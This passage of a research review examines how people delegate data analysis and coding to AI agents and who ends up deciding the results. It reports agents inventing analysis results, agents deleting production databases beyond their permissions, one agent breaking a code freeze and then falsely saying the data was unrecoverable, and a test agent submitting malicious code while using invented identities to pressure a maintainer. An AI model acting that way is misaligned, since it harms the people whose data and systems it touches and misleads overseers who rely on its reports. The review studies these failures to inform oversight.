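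Another AI system audited every run, because in pilot runs some agents that could not open the data files wrote confident reports with invented results. Others repeated the published findings of the red-card study from memory. Of the 4,946 runs in the main experiment, 3,303 (67 per cent) passed the audit. Even with neutral instructions, 23 per cent of runs failed. The failure rate ranged from 5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder. The auditor also ran on Sonnet 4.5, which may have made it more likely to pass Sonnet's runs.

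The runs that passed still reached different conclusions. On the question about TV news, some found that heavy viewers' policy views fit their ideology better, and others found that they fit worse. The agents adjusted for different numbers of variables, used different types of regression, and had different ways of calculating standard errors and combining election years. These results come from prompts with several slants, so agents with neutral instructions may disagree less.

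The prompt had five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, one described it as plausible, and two told the agent to look for support. Between the version that described the hypothesis as implausible and the one that pushed hardest for support, the share of valid analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the TV question and 66 on the programming question.

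This is the study's most striking result, but it is only weak evidence about what happens when a user leaves something out by accident. The strongest prompt told the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis, added "I DONT CARE HOW", and told it not to mention this in the report, so an agent that did so was following the plan it was given. The audit rejected 57 per cent of these runs, but the accepted runs still produced the swing. The people most exposed are therefore those who read the report without seeing the prompt. They could include a user if a developer has added instructions that the user can't see, as in the experiments with opinionated writing assistants.

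Bertran and colleagues also tested a more detailed plan. They gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams in the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's estimate, and the remaining differences came from choices that the team's report did not specify. Specifying the method therefore helps, but the team that wrote this plan had already done the analysis.

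### A hundred analyses and a stated belief

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether a user's opinion alone can change the result of an analysis. Agents received a short description of a scientist with a strong view, then an instruction to analyse the data "rigorously". No prompt asked for a particular result. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, studied the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health and gut bacteria on body weight.

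On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with 42 human teams with opposing views, who analysed the same survey data in an earlier study by George Borjas and Nate Breznau. On average, the "pro-immigration" teams reported that immigration raises support for welfare, and the "anti-immigration" teams reported that it lowers support. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72 per cent of the human gap.

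Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, although the gap fell to 0.8 points. The remaining gap must therefore have come from the agents' choices.

Reviewers found no serious errors in most of these analyses. Across the four questions, 137 of 160 reports (86 per cent) passed a review by a different AI model. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields checked 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and a majority of the three passed 31 reports (78 per cent). Reports from opposing sides passed the AI review about equally often.

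These pass rates are less reassuring than they sound. An AI agent had already checked the statistical inference in each script and repaired it where needed. The human reviewers also often disagreed, and their agreement averaged only 0.30 after correcting for chance. They judged a summary of the one analysis the agent had chosen to report, and the summary did not mention the 99 it had discarded.

Those discarded analyses show how the gap arose. Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round with access to the earlier results. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened with each round, and widened again when each agent picked one of its 100 analyses to report. On every question, the reported result matched the agent's belief more closely than its average result in round ten did.

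For example, two agents found nearly the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare. In its notes, the anti-immigration agent recorded the link as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the link might reflect other differences between countries, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. Both responses are reasonable, and a careful statistician might well prefer the second. The problem is that an agent was more likely to look for a flaw when the result conflicted with its position.

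One of the most important choices was how to measure immigration. Some analyses used the *stock* of immigrants, meaning the share of residents born abroad, and others used the *flow* of people arriving. After adjustment for other choices, a stock measure cut the odds of a positive result to about a ninth, while a flow measure multiplied them by about five. Pro-immigration agents used flow measures more often and stock measures less often. Someone who asks how immigration affects support for welfare may not realise they have to choose between the two.

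The agents' results also looked much more certain than the human teams' results. The gap between opposing agents was 5.7 when measured in standard errors from zero, compared with 0.6 between opposing human teams. A reader who takes statistical significance as a sign of reliability would therefore have been misled more by the agents, even though the agents' estimates of the effect were closer together.

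### Why belief mattered more in one study

Bertran and colleagues found only modest shifts when they told agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible without asking them to confirm it. Miao and colleagues found large shifts. This might be partly because Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, whereas Miao and colleagues usually let agents choose it. But the shift Miao and colleagues found stayed similar when all their agents had to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on one combined score for welfare support.

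The search that Miao and colleagues required is a better explanation. Every agent had to fit 100 models, vary its methods and then choose one result. Beliefs can affect such a search at many points, but have fewer chances to affect an analysis that an agent settles on quickly. Belief made almost no difference in the first round of their study either, and that round most resembles an ordinary request.

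The prompts also differed. Before each round, Miao and colleagues told the agents to recall their "perspective on this research question". In the pro-immigration description, they added that the scientist approaches analysis from this perspective and trusts their own judgment about which findings matter. This comes close to telling the agent to favour some results. Bertran and colleagues told their agents to expect confirmation but "to remain transparent about how strong that confirmation actually is". The studies also used different models and outcome measures, so nobody yet knows how much each difference contributed.

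Someone who asks an agent one question and takes the first answer may therefore do little harm by stating an opinion. The risk is greater for someone who keeps sending the agent back to try other approaches. Even if they do this out of diligence, they are running the same kind of search if some answers satisfy them more than others.

Most people who commission an analysis want to find out the answer, so an agent that confirms what they already believe doesn't put them in control. If the belief is false, the agent's support leaves them worse off. They need control over the choices behind the answer, such as whether to measure the stock or the flow. A user who wants support for an argument does get it, but this harms everyone who trusts the report.

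### Measuring how unusual a result is

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the *m-value*, to show how far a reported result lies from the results of other acceptable analyses. Let t be the reported result, and let T be the result of an acceptable analysis picked at random. Then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

Suppose a shop wants to know how much a price rise reduced its sales, and a consultant reports a drop of 9 per cent. The shop has agents analyse the same sales data in 200 acceptable ways, and only 3 find a drop of 9 per cent or more. The smaller share is 3/200, or 0.015, and m is twice that, or 0.03. If the consultant had reported a drop of 4 per cent, and 90 analyses had found a drop at least that large, m would be 0.9.

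The first result is unusual and the second is typical. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 200 analyses, and two more large drops would have raised the first m-value from 0.03 to 0.05.

A p-value is the probability that, for a given analysis, chance variation in the data would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The m-value instead captures the uncertainty that comes from varying the analysis on the same data. One human analysis of immigration reported a negative effect 12.2 standard errors from zero, which makes its p-value tiny, but its m-value was 0.03.

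To estimate m-values, Miao and colleagues use a procedure they call the *Agentic Bootstrap*:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents play each researcher, and the software records every analysis they try.
3. AI reviewers remove the analyses with serious errors.
4. The reported result is compared with those that remain.

For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses, of which 71 per cent found a negative effect. The middle 95 per cent of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. Someone who relied on the confidence interval in one report would therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty. The whole set cost about $100 to produce.

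Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses from the human teams. Of these, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected if they had been typical of the agents' analyses. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40 per cent for the human teams and 16.7 per cent for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

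There are more innocent explanations. About 20 per cent of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and some teams may have understood the data better than the agents did. An unusual analysis can even be the best one, for example if all the others share a mistake. The m-value also depends on which analyses are included in the comparison, much as the share of variance explained by a plan depends on which plans are considered. Rebuilding the comparison set with a different model and harness left the classification unchanged for 93 per cent of the human reports, so the choice of AI system seems to make only a modest difference here.

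### Choices that a checklist misses

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a user who wants to keep control could list every important choice to settle in the plan. Its system infers which choices analysts made from the code and reports of many analyses, without starting from a list. It groups two actions as alternatives at the same "fork" if one competent analyst could not do both in a single script.

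Balaji and colleagues applied the method to 204 of the red-card analyses by Bertran and colleagues' agents and 19 by human teams. It identified 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis, and sorted them into 317 forks. Most forks were rare. To find the ones that matter most, they looked for forks that at least a quarter of the analyses reached and on which those analyses were genuinely split.

They measured the split by the *effective number of options*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. This number is 2 when the analyses split evenly between two options and 1.2 when they split 90 to 10. Seventeen forks had an effective number above 1.5 and were common enough to count as "pivotal".

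Balaji and colleagues compared the forks with Bertran and colleagues' list of eleven decision points. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91 per cent of that list, but 60 per cent of the decision points that analyses used most often were missing from it. Several of these appeared in more than half the analyses. Open-ended work also revealed actions that few people would think to put on a checklist, such as switching off all the software's warnings, or trying many models and handing over the code for only one.

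Reading the agent's report would not reveal all of these choices either. ForkSCOPE could recover about 64 per cent of the decisions in the agents' code from the reports alone, and 53 per cent of those in the human teams' code. When it compared code and reports directly, it found that the reports did not mention 7 to 9 per cent of decisions at all. This figure is uncertain because using a different model to read the analyses roughly doubled it.

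Of the choices Balaji and colleagues examined, the method for calculating standard errors was most strongly associated with whether an agent concluded that referees were biased. But 36 analytic choices together predicted only about 29 per cent of the variation in these conclusions and 8 per cent of the variation in the size of the effect. Variation among human analyses has been no easier to explain. In a 2022 study of 73 teams working on immigration and welfare, the choices and characteristics that the researchers identified left 95.2 per cent of the variation unexplained.

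This makes it less likely that users could settle a few decisive details in advance and safely leave the rest, though the result may overstate the problem. The count of 317 forks is probably too high, because ForkSCOPE keeps options separate in unclear cases, and repeating the grouping gave totals as low as 281. The study also covers only one dataset, and its agents had prompts ranging from neutral to strongly slanted. A simple experiment with random assignment and a single main outcome would probably leave fewer choices open.

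### Human analysts vary too

Human analysts also disagree when given the same question and data, and the evidence for this has grown since the red-card study. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently re-examined each of 100 claims, one from each of 100 published studies. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance. Most still supported the original study's main claim, according to *Same Data, Different Results* from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. Experienced analysts also often disagreed, and observational studies were less robust than experiments.

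Competent AI agents can disagree, because many questions have no single right analysis. Delegating to AI is no worse in this respect than delegating to people. A professor who gives a research assistant a dataset and a hypothesis leaves the same choices about the analysis open, and may never hear about most of them.

The person who delegates an analysis is not necessarily in control. Each of the 29 teams chose its own control variables and could explain why. Someone who hands the question to an AI agent or a human assistant receives one such analysis without having chosen it. If another equally good analysis would have given a different answer, whoever did the work partly decided the answer. Human assistants have always had this power, but that doesn't help a user who would object to how an agent used it.

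AI also makes it easier for one person to exploit the variation. The red-card project took 20 months and reported all 29 results. One run in Miao and colleagues' experiment produced 100 analyses in about 15 minutes for $1.68, and a user could publish only the most convenient one. Human analysts also have different habits, whereas people who use the same model may all get its usual choice of method. Bertran and colleagues found that the choice of model alone shifted the results systematically.

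The same low cost makes the variation easier to check. Before acting on an analysis, a user can have several models repeat it, ask each to list its choices, and compare their answers. The harness can also save every analysis the agent tried and rejected, a record that human researchers rarely keep. This record helps readers of a published result only if a journal or client requires it, because an analyst who searched for a favourable answer has a reason to leave it out.

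## Records of how people divide decisions with AI in practice

A harness can also record ordinary work, where people have their own reasons for wanting the result. These records show who made which decisions, what users approved and how often they objected. Much of the published data comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools it measures.

### Counting decisions in Claude Code

The largest count of decisions is in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the transcripts. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through each one in three steps:

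1. List the meaningful decisions in the session.
2. Sort them into *planning* decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and *execution* decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use, which commands to run).
3. Attribute each decision to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. In a session with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions, for example, a user with those shares would make 15 decisions (7 planning and 8 execution), and Claude would make the other 35.

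A typical session has about four turns. In each, the user writes a prompt, and Claude takes around ten actions and writes 2,400 words on average. Reading everything Claude writes in four such turns would take 40 minutes at 240 words a minute. In about 2 per cent of sessions, Claude averages more than 100 actions per prompt.

Claude takes about 16 actions per prompt when it makes over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 when the user makes over 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

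It also does more per prompt for people who know the subject. The same model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work, the users' occupations and the model they used. After adjusting for these and for the month, Anthropic found 9 per cent more actions for each step up the scale, or about 41 per cent more from bottom to top.

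People can delegate more per prompt and still keep as much control. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts. The accountant also catches a month-end case that the script mishandles. Claude writes all the code, but the accountant settles the details that matter to an accountant.

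Sessions rated intermediate or higher also reached "verified success" more often, at 28 to 33 per cent compared with 15 per cent for novices. Part of this difference comes from how expertise was rated. The model based its ratings partly on how precisely users gave directions and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them, so a user could be rated a novice because the session was going badly.

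### What the count can miss

The classifier counts all decisions equally. In the earlier example of a web page that crashes when a customer's date of birth is missing, filling in 1 January 1900 is a decision about what code to write, and it counts the same as deciding which file to put the fix in. If Claude makes 32 of 40 execution decisions, the user's share is 20 per cent, even if one of those 32 puts false dates into thousands of records.

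The distinction between planning and execution also differs from the distinction between a plan and the details it leaves open. Suppose a user asks for a bin for deleted bookmarks, and Claude decides that the bin will keep them for 30 days. That is arguably a decision about what to do, but the user's plan left it open. Claude makes 30 per cent of planning decisions, and some of these are therefore probably consequential details. The choice of programming language counts as execution, but a company whose staff know only Python has good reason to specify it in the plan.

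Attributing a decision to one side is hard when Claude proposes an approach and the user agrees. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has formal authority over that choice, but Claude may have real authority if the user couldn't judge the alternatives, and a single label can't record both kinds of authority.

Another limitation is that a model labelled the sessions. Anthropic checked its labels for the type of work against automatic records, and more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But this check doesn't confirm the labels for who made each decision. Anthropic also says that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions, and that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. A model reading a transcript could easily overlook a choice that nobody mentioned, such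 as listing reviewers alphabetically.

The study excludes use through other companies' code editors and unattended use, in which someone runs a single prompt without a conversation or another program calls Claude Code automatically. Anthropic describes unattended use as a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer decisions in unattended use once the work has started, so their share of decisions across all use of Claude Code is probably lower than these averages suggest.

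The 70 and 20 per cent figures are compatible with both hypotheses about control. People might leave execution to the agent because the plan settles what they care about, or because they don't know which of the agent's decisions they would object to.

The success rates don't show which hypothesis is right either. Verified success requires a sign such as a passing test, a matching commit or the user's explicit approval, and the page with false birth dates could have all three. A better test would show users a sample of the decisions Claude made and ask which ones they would spend time or money to change.

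### How often developers object

Objections during the work are the closest thing to such a test in the records. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. They first released the collection in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, about 69 per cent of them from Claude Code. Unlike Anthropic's data, the sessions are public, and the researchers tested their AI judges against labels by human experts.

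In the Claude Code sessions, developers raised problems much more often than Claude did. They corrected Claude, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7 per cent of prompts, and interrupted it in another 4.5 per cent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns.

Frequent objections show that people are exercising control, but also that their first instruction often wasn't enough. They don't show how often a detail was the problem, because pushback includes both reports of failures, such as a button that does nothing, and decisions about details, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for longer. The records also contain no objection when a developer overlooks a choice they would have disliked.

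Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how the developer behaved. *Expert nitpickers* keep a stable goal and correct the agent's work closely, *vague requesters* say little and leave decisions to the agent, *mind changers* switch goals partway through, and a fourth group covers everyone else. Nitpickers were the most common type, even in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that the developer saved to the project. In those sessions, nitpickers made up 36.7 per cent and mind changers 4.6 per cent. Vague requesters and the fourth group made up the rest, and neither was more common than nitpickers, so vague requesters must have made up between 22 and 37 per cent.

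Developers used 59.4 per cent of the code that agents wrote, and most of the rest was code they chose not to keep. They kept more of it when vibe coding:

| Who wrote the saved code | Share of sessions | Agent's code that developers kept | Security flaws added per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | 25.0% | – | 0.12 |
| Both | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Almost entirely the agent (vibe coding) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

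Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher share for vibe coding could mean either that the agent's code suited the task better or that developers checked it less. The security flaws make the second explanation more plausible. Developers pushed back about equally often however much of the code the agent wrote, but vibe-coded changes introduced flaws at nearly four times the rate of code people wrote themselves. A flaw that lets strangers run commands on a server is a consequential detail that the developer probably never saw, since hardly anyone would choose to allow it.

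That comparison relies on an automatic scanner to count flaws, and scanners raise false alarms. Developers also chose when to vibe code, and may have done so in projects or languages where flaws are more common. The developers who publish their sessions are early adopters and may watch their agents more closely than most people do.

Vibe coding grew from under 20 per cent of sessions in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in recent months. If the way of working does cause the difference in flaws, the number of such unseen details is growing quickly.

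### Approving commands and approving plans

Approvals are recorded more clearly than objections, but the record is harder to interpret. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from early 2026, reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97 per cent by August.

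Careless users and careful users of a reliable agent would both have high approval rates. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands, and someone who never read them would approve 100 per cent.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

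This is good evidence of inattention, though the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a study could do real damage. But that assumption wouldn't easily explain why they blocked fewer commands as they saw more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was explaining why automatic checks should replace the prompts.

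Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Plans come up much less often than commands and are about what the user wants, so more people may read them. Felder and colleagues' interviewees often skimmed plans, but the high rejection rate suggests that many users read enough to find something they dislike. Users who ask for a plan may also be the ones who care most about the approach.

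Developers at the software company Atlassian approved 82 per cent of the plans generated by HULA, an agent that writes a plan for a task and then the code, compared with 61 per cent in Claude Code. HULA may have had easier tasks or written better plans, so the higher rate doesn't show that Atlassian's developers paid less attention. Rejecting a plan in Claude Code can also be a request for one more step. A user who rejects a first version and approves a second has a 50 per cent approval rate, but may have got exactly what they wanted.

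Some trust in agents is probably well placed. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that more experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. They may have learned that most commands aren't worth checking and that it is better to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This could give a developer more control than routinely approving every command.

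The extra interruptions could also come from switching off the approval prompts. Users who are prompted before each command can refuse it there. Without the prompts, they can only stop the agent while it works by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise even if users objected no more often than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which agents go wrong more often.

A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off entirely, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a second model checks each action, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

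The second model checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. This could prevent a database deletion more reliably than a tired person would, but the model isn't designed to judge whether a bookmark should be kept for 30 days. The old prompts rarely brought up such choices either, because they were for approving commands. Auto mode leaves the plan and the finished work as the main places where a user can object to these choices.

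### The stakes of what people delegate

A user who never checks the details gives up little control if nothing important depends on them. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of importance depends on the details. They studied 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude's website, a separate product from Claude Code. The Stanford group chose the questions, and Anthropic answered them with its own analysis tool. According to Anthropic (2026), it could review the results only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

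The tool's model sorted each task by how reversible it was, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do.

| Stakes | Typical task | Share of conversations with a task | Users mainly reworked the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private and fully reversible | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | Moderate stakes, partly reversible or within a team | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo or could be costly | 44% | 60% |
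| High | Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal effects | 12% | 52% |

The top two levels, consequential and high-stakes work, made up 56 per cent of conversations that contained a task to carry out. Anthropic summarised this as "over half of Claude conversations", but 34 per cent of conversations contained no task, so the share of all conversations was about 37 per cent. In legal and financial guidance, about 24 per cent of conversations were high-stakes.

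These labels describe the whole task rather than each decision within it. A contract can be high-stakes even if the user left only the layout open, and a private note can contain a detail its writer cares about very much. But an unnoticed choice is more likely to do harm in a contract than in a note.

The person led and the AI assisted in 72 per cent of conversations, rated on a scale from the AI working alone to complete human control. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2 per cent. This was most common for producing documents, and the share reached 58.7 per cent for slide presentations. A landlord who sent five lines, read the draft and asked for a friendlier tone would probably count as leading, whether or not they noticed the draft's promise about the boiler.

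Most of these people gave rather vague instructions, with a most common score of 2 on a scale where 1 means a vague, high-level goal. In 41 per cent of conversations, users asked for the whole result at once, which earned the lowest score for breaking up the work. Instructions were only somewhat more specific when the stakes were higher, but conversations nearly doubled in length, from 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones. People may be using the extra turns to settle details as they see them, as Cocoa's users did, but high-stakes tasks may also be bigger.

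In the last row of the table, users reworked the output less often on high-stakes tasks than on consequential ones, and more often only asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most. But someone asking about a tax problem may want to understand the answer and have no text to rework. The records also end with the conversation, so they don't include any changes people make afterwards in their own documents.

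About half of the conversations contained some *friction*, which Shao and colleagues define as anything that slows a user's progress towards their goal. In 18.8 per cent of these cases, the source was an instruction that left too much out, and in another 42 per cent such an instruction led the model to misread what the user wanted. Together, these cases make up about 30 per cent of all conversations. Gaps in instructions are therefore common in ordinary use, and this count excludes those that caused no visible trouble, such as when the model filled a gap with a plausible guess and the user moved on.

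All these figures depend on how well a model labels conversations. For each question, Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. The labels matched 56 per cent of the time at first, and they revised each question's wording until all ten matched. Because they tested the new wording on the same ten conversations, the final match doesn't show how accurate the labels are on other conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions from its outside partners worked well on the public collection but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read those conversations.

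### Planning moves to AI

In Claude Code, people plan and Claude executes, but this division may not last. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of this work at the company in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

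"Led" means that Claude took the main role while people supervised. This is a stricter standard than collaborating, which AI did on over 90 per cent of the research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Such ratings can use a scale like the one in Ho (2026), *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which scores more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated them.

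The 26 per cent is a share of work, so it can't be compared directly with the 30 per cent of planning decisions that Claude made in ordinary coding sessions. "Supervised" can also cover different arrangements. One researcher might choose the question, approve the experiment's design and check the analysis, while another only reads a summary at the end. Claude could lead in both cases, but the first researcher decides far more of what happens.

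Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company may not be typical, since its staff know Claude unusually well and can use models before anyone else. The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months could also come from a more gradual change in how people work, if many tasks were already just below the threshold for "led". Even so, the jump is strong evidence that planning doesn't have to stay with people just because they do most of it now.

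In an essay from June 2026, Anthropic describes AI's role in research as rising from carrying out tasks, to designing the approach, to choosing the problem. At the first level, a researcher who asks how immigration affects support for the welfare state can still specify whether to measure the stock of immigrants or the flow. At the second, the AI system decides that along with the rest of the method, and the researcher's plan may be only the question. At the third, the system also proposes the question, and the researcher can only decide whether to accept it.

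## Case reports of delegated work

Usage records count the decisions that people leave to AI systems, but they rarely show the result of any one decision. A case report follows a single piece of work from the instruction to the result. It can show that something is possible, and often how it happened. It gives little indication of how common a problem is, because people are more likely to publish an account when an agent deletes a database than when it does what they wanted.

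### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost the live database its customers depend on. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

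PocketOS had given the agent a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a login credential didn't match, the agent searched the local files instead of stopping to ask, found a token (a password for software) with broad powers, and used it to delete a storage volume, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* notes that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this.

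The agent's critical choice was to delete a volume without checking what was on it. Someone reviewing a plan for the original task would almost certainly not have caught this, because the credential problem came up only after the agent had started work. A person could have caught it by seeing the deletion request with the volume's name.

Forbidding deletions in advance may not have been enough either. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge advises caution about such details because some come from the chatbot. An explanation that a model writes afterwards may reflect the question more than the facts, and it is not a log of what led to the deletion.

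Accounts also differ on who gave the agent access. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to the developer's decision to let the agent into the production environment, whereas in the other accounts the agent gained access on its own. Both may be partly right, because PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it and so unknowingly set the agent's permissions. The date is also uncertain. A report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

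PocketOS first had to restore from a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the lost data from off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway also added a delay before deletions take effect. The delay gives a person time to reverse an agent's bad choice, as Aghion and Tirole's "contingent delegation" requires, though it doesn't stop the agent from making one.

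A similar loss in July 2025 was harder to blame on a gap in the instructions. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit and posting about it on X. He had declared a freeze, barring further changes without his approval. The agent still ran a command that erased a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

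Lemkin had already specified the detail that mattered, so a closer look at the plan would have revealed nothing to correct, but nothing enforced his instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which would have prevented this deletion. He also promised a mode for planning without changing code, but that mode protects the database only while the user is planning.

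### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

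AISI set the goal and the target network. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. This resembles Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of the worker and the vase, where the employer relies on an implied term. An error in some prompts also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. The error can't fully explain the behavior, since the agent also exceeded the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

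In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have helped. They replayed the worst run in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted the code, and edited the summary of its earlier work. The edits indicated, for example, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 carried on in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25 samples.

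Stating the rule therefore made far more difference than supplying the facts from which a person would have inferred it. This supports putting constraints into the plan, though a 12 per cent failure rate is high for an act of this kind. The rule appeared in the agent's summary, and the agent might have followed it more often if it had been in the original instructions.

The replays also give a reason to doubt the common practice of reviewing a plan by asking the agent about it. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered direct questions by saying that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task with the same information, it attacked anyway. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often showed this gap between answer and action. Such an agent could answer a reviewer's questions correctly, have its next steps approved, and still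 act wrongly.

Reading the agent's reasoning might not have helped much more. Mythos 5 often wrote, on poor evidence, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. A hurried reviewer might have accepted that reasoning. The maintainer was in a better position because he or she could judge the code itself.

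AISI (2026) thinks the case matters outside testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is because the models were trained better or because they are better at noticing a test.

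How often agents do such things varies widely with the set of runs examined. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In a separate search of its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth incident, and that a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

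Neither figure is an estimate for everyday work, where agents usually work on easier tasks with their safeguards on. In Anthropic's four incidents, the decisive mistake was in the instructions, which described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access when a faulty setup had connected it to the internet. A reviewer who checked the plan against the instructions would have found that they agreed.

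### Rules that existed only in the old code

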